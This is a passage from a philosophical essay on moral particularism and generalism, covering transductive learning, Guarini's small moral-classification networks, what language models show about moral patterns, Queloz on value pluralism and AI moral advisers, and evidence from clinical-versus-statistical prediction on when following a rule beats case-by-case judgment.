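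Leibowitz also observes that people can tell that an act is dangerous without a list of everything that could make an act dangerous. The example is good evidence that people don't need such a list, but it may also help generalists. All those acts are dangerous because they are likely to cause harm, and that is a short principle. People can therefore lack a complete list of what matters even when a simple principle covers the whole subject.

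McKeever and Ridge have another argument, about how much moral knowledge comes from experience. We can observe that the landlord threatened his tenant, but we don't seem to observe that the threat was wrong. Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023) that many people on both sides think basic moral knowledge is a priori, meaning it doesn't depend on experience. This would help explain how people can judge an act before anyone has done it. McKeever and Ridge say the a priori part is a principle, to which we add the observed facts. Dancy has to say that we know a priori what is a reason in this particular case, even though things could have been otherwise, and Leibowitz agrees that this is hard to believe. He suggests that particularists appeal instead to rough generalizations, such as that keeping a promise normally counts in favour of an act. Or they could appeal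 to supervenience, though it isn't much help in judging any particular case. Leibowitz replies that exceptionless principles aren't much help yet either, since McKeever and Ridge haven't identified any.

### Learning without inferring a rule

Gilbert Harman questioned the assumption, shared by everyone in this argument so far, that a learner who moves from old cases to a new one must have picked up something general. His *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005) draws on results from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can generalize from data. In ordinary induction, a learner infers a general rule from old cases and then applies it to new ones. In transduction, she goes directly from the old cases to particular new cases, and may use the features of the new cases to help classify them.

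Suppose we can rate the pressure behind a promise from 0 to 10. A judge has two settled cases: a promise made under pressure of 1 binds, and a promise made under pressure of 9 doesn't. If she uses induction, she might draw a line halfway between them, at 5, and conclude that no promise made under more pressure than that binds, including a new one at 6.

If she uses transduction, she first looks at all the new cases she has to judge. Suppose these are at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.5. Together with the two settled cases, they form one group from 1 to 6 and another from 8.5 to 9. It seems natural to divide them at the gap, so the promise at 6 binds. She can decide this without finding a line that works for every promise anyone might make.

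Harman argues that it can be reasonable to use transduction because it can do better than inferring a general rule first. If so, a person may be justified in a moral judgment that she hasn't based on any exceptionless principle, even an unconscious one. Harman thinks it is a difficult empirical question whether people actually reason this way.

This helps particularists, because it shows that a good learner need not accept a general rule. But transduction works only if the cases are related in some orderly way. If promises at 2 and 3 were no more likely to be alike than promises at 2 and 9, the groups would not help anyone judge a new case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could therefore accept Harman's point about the learner and still say that the acts share a pattern.

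Transduction is also an odd method for a judge, because the verdict on one case can depend on which other cases are judged with it. If the new cases had been at 6, 7 and 8, the widest gap would have been between 1 and 6, and the judge would have ruled that the promise at 6 did not bind. The method might still make fewer mistakes overall, but if there are moral facts and the promise is the same, one of these two verdicts is false.

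### Jack, Jill and a small neural network

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might provide an answer. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the ones the trainer wants. In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland similarly proposes networks as a model of how people store and use moral knowledge.

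Marcello Guarini tested this in experiments he began publishing in 2006. His purpose, according to *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), was to understand how people reason about ethics, not to build a machine for practical use. His networks were tiny by today's standards. The one in his 2013 paper had 8 input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and one output unit, plus 24 units that stored a copy of what the network had processed so far. It took in short descriptions one phrase at a time. In each, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with one of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, then tested it on 267 more.

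He never gave the network a moral principle. Its training cases included only four in which someone killed to escape a burden that others had forced on them, all labelled impermissible, and only four in which someone allowed a death for the same reason, all labelled permissible. The network still gave the same answers in all 33 test cases of each kind.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally, treating the values of its 24 hidden units as coordinates in a 24-dimensional space. Permissible and impermissible cases lay at opposite ends of the dimension along which the cases varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people tended to move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escape from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a meaningless blank and kept the escape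 from a burden, the network classified the act as permissible. When he gave it only "Jack kills Jill", which it had not been given alone before, it classified the act as impermissible.

Guarini concluded that each of these features pushes the network's verdict in a constant direction, though with varying strength. His most interesting evidence came from cases of killing to escape a burden, which the hidden units placed nearer to the permissible cases even though the output was still "impermissible". He thinks this is hard to explain if the network treats "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole. On his view, killing and escaping a burden pull in opposite directions at both the hidden and output stages, and killing gains weight at the output stage. He presents this as a middle position between Dancy and the generalists, since the weight of a reason depends on its context but its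 direction doesn't.

The experiments answer Garfield's question about how anyone could learn a complicated pattern that nobody has stated. They are much weaker evidence about whether reasons vary. Guarini chose the right answers himself, so if killing always counts against an act in those answers, we should expect the same in the network. If he had trained a network on cases in which duress cancels promises, it would presumably have learned that instead. The test cases were also new combinations of familiar phrases. A particularist who thinks that shoelaces might matter one day would want to see how the network handled a consideration that was absent from its training.

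### What language models add

Current language models can answer questions about a far wider range of cases than those involving Jack and Jill. Someone can describe the tenant and her landlord in ordinary words and get a moral verdict with reasons from a model, although nobody has given it a complete rule for when a threat cancels a promise. This counts against the idea that a judge must be able to list everything that could matter before she can judge new cases.

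Language models don't show that a judge can do without principles. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains principles such as "keep your promises" and "treat people fairly" as well as millions of particular judgments. A model might have learned from the principles, the cases or both. To support Dancy, a model would have to judge well without having been trained on any principles, and it would be very hard to remove every principle from human writing.

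A language model can't work by looking up answers either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the weights in any model, even one with a trillion (10¹²). So whatever the model has learned is far shorter than a list of cases. It is also finite, so someone with enough patience could write down all the weights and the arithmetic that turns a description into a verdict. Unlike Harman's transductive judge, a model with fixed weights has, in effect, one general rule that covers every case it can be given, even if nobody can put that rule into words.

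This pattern in the weights is all that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need, provided that the verdicts are accurate, since they never said that people could state the pattern. If a model judged new cases correctly from descriptions containing only non-moral terms, that would be evidence against the stronger thesis about shapelessness, because its weights would group the wrong acts together without using the word "wrong". McDowell's followers could fairly reply that the model had learned from a vast record of what people find cruel or outrageous, which is roughly how he thinks anyone learns, and that it might fail on cases unlike any in that record. But if a finite set of weights or a finite human brain never failed, that would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no pattern at all.

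Such a model is less of a problem for Dancy's view. He claims only that moral thought can do without principles and, as Tsu notes, doesn't accept that particularism is just the claim that morality is shapeless. A trillion numbers that nobody can read are not a principle in the sense he meant, because no one could teach them to a child or appeal to them in an argument.

McKeever and Ridge need a pattern that people can state, because they say that the wise person can state it. Anyone who wants principles as guides needs one too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy calls principles crutches at best, which a morally sensitive person wouldn't need, but the people who do need them can only use principles that can be stated. It may be possible to extract a usable principle from a network. Guarini distinguishes standards implicit in the weights from standards someone has made explicit,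 and he warns that making them explicit can go wrong. A model's own statement of its principles might therefore not match how it judges.

Generalists who believe in principles as standards need more than a pattern, because a standard has to explain why acts are wrong. People can state a pattern that doesn't explain this. "Acts that people go to great trouble to hide are wrong" would probably do better than chance, but hiding a theft isn't what makes it wrong. A network could learn a pattern like this and judge many cases correctly. Suppose researchers found that a model gives promises less weight whenever a description mentions a knife. They would learn something about how the model reaches its verdict on the traveller, but they would still have to ask whether a knife does cancel a promise, and if so, why.

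## Could a more systematic judge be less accurate for that reason?

Any judge can follow the wrong pattern. Some particularists think there is a worse danger, which is that a judge can go wrong because she insists on following a pattern at all. A particularist who is also a moral realist could argue like this:

1. A judge is accurate to the degree that her verdicts match the moral facts.
2. What a feature contributes to the rightness or wrongness of an act varies from case to case, in ways that no usable set of principles captures.
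3. Making a judge more systematic means making her carry a feature's contribution over from one case to the next.
4. So a more systematic judge will go wrong where the contribution changes, and she will go wrong because she is systematic.

Much of the support for this comes from Dancy, who reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that particularists like to say generalists will make bad decisions. One reason is that generalism seems to allow a judge to infer that a feature must matter in this case because it mattered in another. If it doesn't matter here, she has made a mistake that her principle makes look like good reasoning.

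His other complaint is that people of principle filter the features of a case through their principles, which distorts how much each feature matters. Suppose a judge has principles about promises, harm and honesty. She hears that a man missed his brother's wedding because he had promised to cover a colleague's shift. She asks whether he had also promised to go to the wedding, and learns that he hadn't. She may then find nothing to weigh against the promise to cover the shift, although the brother had no other family at the wedding. Dancy also worries that principles make people hard to move, and says that "incorrigible error is the worst of all worlds". But as he points out, people can be just as stubborn about a single case.

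In *Moral Vision* (1988), David McNaughton called principles at best useless and at worst a hindrance in finding out which act is right. If he is right, thirty years of studying moral theory would give nobody an advantage over a decent, observant person who had never studied it.

These remarks are not independent evidence for particularism. If a judge's principles were true and complete, her filter would let through everything that mattered. Dancy thinks the filter distorts because he already thinks generalism is false. So the argument depends on its second premise.

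### Testing the premises

Realists can accept the first premise. Philosophers who think moral truth is whatever follows from the most coherent set of principles must reject it, because on their view the right system could never lead a judge away from the truth.

The premise is about verdicts, though, while the rest of the argument is about what features contribute. In the toy formula for promises, a promise counts for 3, duress reduces that to 0, and a serious cost takes off 2. A judge who gives every promise a 3 will tell the traveller to pay the robber even if his family needs the money, since 3 − 2 = 1, when the correct score is −2. But if the payment would ruin his family, and this counts for −5, she gets −2 where the correct score is −5. Both scores mean he should keep his money, so her verdict is right even though she is wrong about the promise. A judge can therefore misread reasons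 much more often than she reaches false verdicts.

Generalists attack the second premise. Variation alone doesn't rule out principles, and McNaughton himself later showed how a short list of duties can produce much of it. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* he defends Ross against the charge of being unsystematic. Ross thought that the duty to obey the law usually rests on three more basic duties. Citizens owe the state gratitude, they have implicitly promised to obey by staying, and the laws do good. Under a very bad government the laws may do no good, so the duty is weaker. Dancy uses illegality as an example of a reason that varies, but here three unvarying duties explain much of the variation. McNaughton adds that nobody denies Euclid's geometry is a system just because it has five axioms instead of one.

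Ross gives no rule for reaching an overall verdict when basic duties conflict. He says only that some duties are by nature weightier than others, and that a less weighty duty can still override a weightier one.

The word "usable" makes the second premise easier to defend than particularism is. True and complete principles may exist under this premise, as long as no judge can have and apply them. The argument could also work with the weaker premise that this particular judge's principles leave something out. That is probably true of every judge so far, and a generalist can agree, since hardly any generalist claims to have a complete set of principles. But on this reading, the loss of accuracy comes from incomplete principles, and better principles might fix it.

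The third premise is false as it stands. A judge whose principle is "a promise counts unless someone obtained it by an unjust threat" gives weight to the promise in the lunch date case and none in the robber case. She is systematic, even though she doesn't carry the promise's contribution over from one case to the other. She does carry over the principle, along with whatever it omits. Suppose a man with dementia promises his house to a stranger who was kind to him that afternoon. Nobody threatened him, so her principle implies that the promise counts. If she follows it, she goes wrong because it doesn't take his dementia into account.

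She may have gone wrong for some reason other than being systematic, since a judge with no principles and no understanding of dementia might have said the same thing. We can blame her system only if she would have seen the problem without it.

### Orderly verdicts and forced ones

Suppose a judge decides a hundred cases one at a time, and a colleague later notices that all her verdicts follow from four principles. This makes her systematic in one sense, but the principles didn't influence her decisions, so they can't have made her less accurate. Her verdicts may be orderly because the moral facts are orderly.

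Another judge decides the same cases, finds that ninety-two of her verdicts fit the four principles, and changes the other eight. Her record may end up identical to the first judge's. Whether the changes improved it depends on whether the original eight verdicts were mistakes or correct verdicts that the principles couldn't explain.

People in other fields regularly adjust their results to fit a rule, and they are often right to. A surveyor measures the angles of a triangular field and gets 61, 60 and 62 degrees. The angles should add up to 180, so she takes a degree off each, which probably makes her figures more accurate. But suppose a navigator measures the triangle formed by the North Pole and two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other. He gets three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The surveyor's rule doesn't hold for his triangle, because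 the earth is round, so if he reduces each angle to 60 degrees to fit it, he replaces three correct measurements with three wrong ones.

Ross and Henry Sidgwick disagreed about how far a moral philosopher should systematize common-sense morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Sidgwick thought the philosopher should look for "unity of principle, and consistency of method", even if common-sense morality had to change as a result. Ross compared moral convictions to the observations a scientist starts from, and refused to give them up for a simpler theory. He accepted that some convictions, like some observations, are mistaken, but thought we should drop one only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

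Ross's rule is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds, because a principle that fits ninety-two firm convictions has a lot of support when it clashes with the ninety-third. Still, the rule requires the second judge to ask how sure she is of each of her eight misfits. She shouldn't change them all just because they don't fit.

An artificial judge trained only on particular cases might turn out to follow a few principles. Another might learn to agree with a written list because its training penalized every departure from it. The two might differ only in cases where something matters that the list doesn't mention, such as that of the man with dementia, so a developer would need such cases to tell them apart.

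### What the argument does not excuse

The argument is against only two of the things people call consistency: treating a feature as the same reason in every case, and deriving verdicts from a few principles. It does not justify holding contradictory beliefs or treating identical cases differently.

Particularism also doesn't excuse a judge whose verdicts change when someone rewords the case. Suppose she reads a hundred cases, each in two wordings that state exactly the same facts, and her two verdicts differ in twenty of the cases. If every case has one right answer, at least twenty of her two hundred verdicts are false, so she can't be more than 90 per cent accurate. She can't reply that every case is different, because the two wordings describe the same case. If the second wording helped her notice something she had missed, she should correct her first verdict.

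### Truths that do not form a system

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that reasons change from case to case. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Asked in an interview how language models could get a full picture of the world from training data with gaps and mistakes, Amodei answered that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". He said that true things connect with each other and lies don't fit in.

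For this to work, Queloz argues, truths must support one another as well as being free of contradiction, so that we can infer some from the rest. He borrows an illustration from Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross, in the middle of the left-hand column. Suppose someone knows that there is exactly one cross, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. She can work out that the right-hand column is empty without being told. A learner can fill gaps in this way, and can also catch errors. Witnesses who agree on a false story may fool a detective for a while, but eventually the story will clash with something he knows.

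Inference can also spread mistakes. Queloz cites a principle named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Since the earth is round, it is also true that either the earth is round or grass isn't green. Someone who keeps believing that either-or statement, and then supposes that the earth isn't round, has to conclude that grass isn't green. In practice people would give up the either-or statement instead. But a judge who is certain that every promise counts, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit, can end up with many false beliefs about robbers.

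Queloz doubts that truths about value form a web like Amodei's. He relies on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who think there are several distinct values that often conflict by their nature, as justice does with mercy. They also think many values have no common measure and no general rule determines which comes first. If so, we shouldn't expect truths about them to fit together neatly. Thomas Nagel, whom Queloz quotes, says that truths in science, mathematics and history have to form a consistent system, but that our beliefs about value are not an attempt to describe a single world.

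David Wiggins and Williams gave a related reason in 1978. Chemists and physicists explain the variety of ordinary things by finding order at a level too small to see. Wiggins and Williams thought that ethics has no such level, because hardly anything in it is hidden. In physics, the simplest theory that fits the observations may be simple because it describes that order. They saw no reason to prefer the simplest theory in ethics.

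Suppose a dying man asks whether his son is on his way, when the son died that morning. Honesty favours telling him, but kindness counts against it. When two beliefs about geography conflict, one of them is wrong and we look for the mistake. Queloz thinks a conflict between values may involve no mistake. We have to judge which value matters more here, and the other still leaves us with regret or a reason to make amends.

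Queloz concludes that filtering for consistency can distort a model's picture of value. He mentions a 2024 project in which Nick Feng and colleagues used a language model to extract normative requirements, then filtered them for consistency. If the truths themselves conflict, Queloz says, such a filter removes part of what the model was supposed to learn. Averaging can distort the picture too. If half the people in the training data put honesty first and the other half put kindness first, a model that averages their priorities will reflect a view that none of them holds.

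Queloz's argument does not require holism, the view that a feature can count differently in different cases. It relies on pluralism, the view that features can conflict within a case without a common measure. Ross could accept Queloz's argument and reject Dancy's, because he thought that promises always count and that no rule settles conflicts between duties. The toy formula for promises fits holism but not this pluralism, since what a promise contributes varies but a single sum settles every case.

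The two views also predict different mistakes. If Dancy is right, a systematic judge may think the traveller's promise counts when it doesn't. If Queloz is right, she may correctly see that honesty and kindness both count, but wrongly measure them on one scale.

Ruth Chang's work, which Queloz cites, makes this last mistake more precise. Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", which differs from one being better and from both being equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, and neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher consulting salary would settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A judge who gives each option a score can't say they are on a par, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. If Chang is right, this judge will be wrong about every such pair, whatever scores she chooses. Chang's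 critics can reply that one career is better and we don't know which, or that "better" is vague.

### Conflict without contradiction

Realists should be careful about how much of this they accept. Queloz sometimes writes as if truths about value could be inconsistent with each other. But if two statements really contradict each other, at most one of them is true, and this applies to ethics too.

Most of his examples don't require contradictory truths. "Honesty counts in favour of telling the dying man" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true because each states a contributory reason, just as "the flat is cheap" and "the flat is damp" can both be true.

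Dilemmas are harder. Suppose the woman with the lunch date ought to be at the restaurant at noon and also ought to be at the hospital at noon. This leads to a contradiction only if we add two principles. One is that if she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. The other is that if she ought to do something, she can do it. Together these imply that she can be in both places at noon, which is false. Kantians usually conclude that one of the duties was never real. Williams instead rejected the first principle, which lets both duties stand. Either way, a realist can describe her situation without believing a contradiction.

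This narrows Queloz's warning but doesn't remove it. Requiring a model's judgments to be logically consistent need not remove any true ones. A filter does remove true ones if it treats a reason for an act and a reason against it as a contradiction and deletes one of them. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues built a model, Kaleido, that avoids this. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it lists the values involved and marks each as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly either. The list can show honesty opposing the lie and the friend's well-being supporting it, and still be consistent.

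Realists can more easily accept the other half of Queloz's claim, that truths about value may not support one another. The length of a river doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but nobody can work out the length of the Danube from the length of the Thames. Moral facts could be similar. Queloz credits Sophie Grace Chappell with stressing that one can be a realist about values and still deny that they form a system. On this view, the fact that honesty matters is as real as any other, but we can infer little from it about how much kindness matters, so a judge who relies on that inference is guessing.

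Two of Queloz's arguments are awkward for a realist, however. One is Nagel's remark that beliefs about value don't describe a single world. A realist who accepts this has to explain what makes those beliefs accurate. The other is Queloz's suggestion that the normative landscape is what many different traditions have left behind, and that history was unlikely to produce anything tidy. This explains well why people's values are a jumble, but if moral facts are independent of what people think, they might still be orderly. Realists who deny that there is a system do better to rely on cases like the dying man's, where honesty and kindness don't look like two amounts of the same thing.

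### Advice for one person or for everyone

Queloz also concludes that even if an AI system weighed every relevant consideration and recommended an act, the person who asked it for moral advice would still have to ask herself whether to do it. Nobody else can answer that question for her. The more often values conflict without a common measure, the more her answer will depend on what matters most to her.

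Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argued that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones trained on a person's own values. This view is appealing because an adviser that bases its recommendation on a woman's past priorities may take over the part of the decision that was hers to make. It may also hold her to priorities she is beginning to doubt.

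Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agreed that the lack of system in ethics counts against personalized advisers, but argued that it limits general ones too. One limit, suggested by his first paper, is that a general adviser can only advise on what to do in a certain kind of situation, so the person must still decide whether to act on that advice in her own situation.

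Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, takes the other side and prefers personalized advisers. He thinks moral dilemmas belong to particular people, and that general remarks about autonomy won't help someone deciding on a dying parent's care. He also objects that an adviser built on a single moral theory would go on defending that theory however much the user's outlook changed. But he admits that personalized advisers have the problem of working out, when a user starts to act against her stated values, whether she has changed her mind or is just weak-willed.

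If the aim is accuracy, a realist has reason to distrust personalized advice. An adviser that reasons from a user's own values will be accurate only where those values are correct, so it would give a cruel man cruel advice. Some facts about a person, such as a promise she made to her father, change what she ought to do, but they are facts about the case, and a general adviser needs them just as much. The exception is a choice between options that are on a par. If no moral fact settles which career the woman should choose, an adviser can leave the choice to her without being inaccurate, but it would be mistaken to say that one career is better.

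### What a realist can defend

The original argument claimed too much, because a systematic judge can allow for any variation that her principles describe. But a realist can defend a conditional version of it. Suppose there are moral facts, and a judge's principles leave out something those facts depend on. Suppose also that she would often notice the missing factor if she considered the case without her principles. If she then follows her principles over her own judgment of the case, being systematic will make her get some cases wrong that she would otherwise have got right.

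This makes her less accurate overall only if her own reading is right more often than her principles in the cases where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree in ten cases out of a hundred, each with a yes-or-no answer, and her reading is right in seven of the ten. If she follows the principles, she loses seven correct verdicts and gains three. If her reading is right in only three, following the principles gives her four more correct verdicts than following her reading.

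A generalist can accept all of this, since it is possible to believe that complete moral principles exist and admit that nobody has them yet. The generalist would improve the principles until they stop overruling correct verdicts. A particularist thinks that however much the judge improves them, there may always be another case like the man with dementia.

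## Consistency as a protection against error and bias

A judge whose principles overlook dementia will get some cases wrong, but she may still make fewer mistakes overall than she would without them. People bend their judgments in their own favour, get tired, and answer the same question differently on different days. Generalists can therefore defend principles as a protection against these failings without claiming that the principles are complete. Even a particularist about standards could use principles as guides for this reason, though Ridge and McKeever, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say they know of nobody who holds this position.

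### Making an exception of oneself

Suppose a man promises to help his sister move house on Saturday, and on Friday a friend offers him a ticket to the cup final, which is the same day. By the evening he has noticed that his sister has other helpers, that she asked him very late, and that the final comes only once a year. He still thinks most people should keep a promise like his, but he has persuaded himself that his case is different.

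Special pleading is excusing oneself from a plain duty by pointing to some difference in one's own case. Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from backsliding, in which someone knows what he ought to do and fails to do it. He accepts that special pleading is a real worry for particularists, because anyone who wants an excuse can find such a difference.

A principle might help because the man can adopt it before he has anything to gain by breaking it. If he decided years ago to keep his promises unless someone would come to serious harm, he will find it harder to make an exception for a football match. Robert Nozick, and later McKeever and Ridge, add that a principle gains symbolic meaning when people state it publicly, so that breaking it or adding a convenient exception comes to stand for a lack of commitment to morality in general. McKeever and Ridge also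 cite evidence from the psychologist George Ainslie that public resolutions help people stop smoking by keeping them from thinking that one more cigarette won't matter. But this is mainly evidence about backsliding, since the smoker has already decided to stop. As Dancy points out, people can need help sticking to a decision whether or not they used a principle to reach it.

Dancy's remedy for special pleading is to look at the case again, as hard as one can, and ask whether one is really so different from everyone else. He admits that this can fail, but says that appealing to a principle can fail too. Generalists think his advice is unrealistic, and they have a point. A second look is better at correcting carelessness than self-interest, because the person looking again still wants the same outcome.

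Self-interest can distort principles as well. The man might decide that missing the final would be a serious harm, and a landlord might have believed all his life that property rights come before everything else. It would be safer to ask someone with nothing at stake, even if that person had no principles about promises. The man's old resolution helps in a similar way, because he had no ticket when he made it.

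### Being predictable

Brad Hooker has argued that particularism is bad as well as wrong, partly because people need to be able to predict what others will do. Suppose a woman is thinking of lending her cousin £2,000, which he promises to repay in June. If she expects him to wait until June and then decide whether his promise counts for anything, she may not lend him the money. If many people treated promises this way, society would lose much of what it gains from cooperation.

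Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. This is plausible for a cousin she has known all her life. A stranger is harder to predict, because she would have to foresee both the circumstances in June and how the stranger will judge them.

Generalists often defend principles by saying that they can have exceptions and that people need judgment to apply them. But the more exceptions and judgment a principle involves, the less the woman can learn from it about June. Ridge and McKeever accept that generalists need to show that people who combine hedged principles with judgment are more predictable than people who use judgment alone.

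A man who always breaks his word is predictable but still acts wrongly. However, predictability can affect what is right. If the cousin has led her to rely on his promise, her reliance is itself a reason for him to pay.

In a related argument, Stephen Darwall claims that moral obligation depends on people being able to hold one another accountable in the right way, and that they can do this only if they have principles they can state publicly. Particularists can reply that saying "you said you'd be there, and I waited an hour" is a perfectly good way to hold someone to account, even though it states no principle.

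### Who needs a system

How much people need principles may depend on what they need them for. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) describes five purposes that organizing thoughts into a system can serve. Some concern for consistency is necessary for having beliefs at all, because someone who didn't mind contradicting himself about a stick would hardly count as having a view of it. People also understand a thought by seeing what follows from it and what supports it. They test new claims against what they already accept, and they look for tensions among their old beliefs. Finally, an orderly body of thought is easier to teach and remember.

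Queloz thinks that how systematic an AI model needs to be depends on which of these purposes matters and who is using the model. A chatbot that keeps someone company needs to be consistent enough to seem to have a point of view. A model that supplies trivia needs less consistency, and a model that derived everything it said from first principles would be useless for most conversations.

The demand for principles is much stronger when people need to check a decision for bias. Suppose a hospital ethics committee gives the only available liver to one of two patients. The other patient can reasonably ask which principle the committee used and whether it applied that principle to both of them. A friend who advises one of the patients about telling his children he is ill doesn't owe anyone such an explanation. In *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, Cueni and Queloz (2021) similarly argue that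 the demand for ethical theory belongs in the public decision-making of modern societies and is weaker elsewhere.

This seems right, but it is only partly an argument about accuracy. The patient might reasonably prefer a rule she can check to a wise committee she can't, even if the committee would make slightly better decisions. Even when a decision follows from a principle, the principle may be unfair, or the committee may not have actually relied on it. Queloz also doesn't want an AI that changes its principles whenever its users dislike them.

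### Rules against experts

McKeever, Ridge and Väyrynen treat principles as a strategy for acting well, and ask how reliably it leads people to do the right thing for good reasons. That depends on the people using the principles as well as on the principles themselves, which is why utilitarians have often recommended common-sense rules. A rule can also make a vague principle easier to use. "Punish people only as they deserve" is little help to a judge until someone adds that the punishment should be proportional to the crime. She then at least knows to rank crimes by seriousness.

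Particularists worry that this strategy makes people inflexible. In *Moral Reasons*, Dancy describes someone who won't make the decision the facts plainly support, because he can't see how to square it with an earlier one. Whether this inflexibility does more damage than special pleading and carelessness is partly an empirical question. Ridge and McKeever mention a proposal by Zamzow to look at other fields, where researchers have compared rules with expert judgment and could check the answers.

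The psychologist Paul Meehl started this research with a 1954 book reviewing about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had made the same kind of prediction, such as how a patient would fare. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later reported much the same result from 136 studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6 to 16 per cent. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found that formulas had a 13 per cent advantage in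 its most stringent sample.

Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) tested whether a formula could predict better than a psychologist when it was fitted to her judgments rather than to known outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the eleven weights that best reproduced her ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then used those weights to rate the patients again.

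The models were more accurate than 86 per cent of the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, the figure was still 79 per cent. But the improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis and the typical model's had 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

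Meehl had chosen this task because many psychologists thought that the meaning of each score depended on the others, so that simply adding up the scores should work badly. They were holists about the questionnaire, and they may have been partly right. Goldberg found slight signs that the psychologists' ratings contained some accurate information that an additive model couldn't capture. The models lost that information, but they also removed the psychologists' inconsistency from one patient to the next, which had been a larger source of error. Generalists who defend imperfect principles hope that in ethics, too, consistency will prevent more errors than the principles introduce.

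*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even the weights hardly mattered. For Goldberg's patients, Dawes and a colleague picked weights at random, after making sure that each score counted in the right direction. These did about as well as the models of the psychologists (a correlation of 0.30), and equal weights did better (0.34). At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later opinions of them. An equal weighting of the students' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their college had a correlation of 0.48.

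Dawes explains this by saying that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

### The broken leg

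Meehl saw that there were exceptions. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on most Friday evenings, but a psychologist knows that he broke his leg on Tuesday. She should ignore the formula this week. The man with dementia who promised to give away his house is a similar exception to a principle about promises, and a particularist might say that ethics is full of such exceptions.

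People tend to see exceptions to a rule where there aren't any. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a study by Leli and Filskov in which a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83 per cent of new cases, while experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent. When the clinicians could see the rule's diagnosis and were free to depart from it, they were right in 75 per cent of cases, so they would have done better by always following it.

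Dawes also reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula of Goldberg's because it made obvious errors. It probably did, but as far as Dawes knew, nobody had found a clinician who made fewer errors overall. People remember the one case where a formula was absurdly wrong more easily than the many where their own judgment was slightly wrong.

A good broken-leg exception rests on a fact that anyone can check and that plainly affects the answer. Dementia fits fairly well. Anyone can check that a cup final comes only once a year, but it is much less clear that this affects what the man owes his sister.

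### When a rule has the smaller error

An invented example helps show how often a rule can be wrong and still be worth following. Suppose a judge decides afresh in each case how much compensation one person owes another, and each case has a right answer. Her errors average zero, so she has no bias, but they have a standard deviation of 2 (in hundreds of pounds). Her mean squared error, the average of the squares of her errors, is therefore 4.

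Now suppose she could follow a rule instead. The rule gives the right answer in ordinary cases, but it leaves something out and so is wrong by 5 in a share p of cases. Its mean squared error is 25p, which is below 4 whenever p is below 16 per cent, so she should follow the rule even if it is wrong in one case out of seven.

This example makes the rule look better than it is, because it assumes she applies the rule perfectly. If the rule mentions "unjust threats", she will sometimes misjudge which threats are unjust. If this adds a random error with a mean square of 1, the threshold falls to 12 per cent.

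She could also follow the rule except when she thinks she sees a broken leg. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve and she uses her own answer whenever it differs from the rule's by 4 or more. The mean squared errors are as follows.

| Share of cases the rule gets wrong | Always follow the rule | Judge every case afresh | Follow the rule unless one's own answer is at least 4 away |
|---|---|---|---|
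| 3% | 0.75 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 4.5 |

Making exceptions works best in the middle row. It does harm in the top row, because the rule is nearly always right there and she departs from it mostly when her judgment is at its worst. In an ordinary case, her answer can be 4 away from the rule's only if she is wrong by at least 4. So a strong feeling that a case is special is better evidence when special cases are fairly common.

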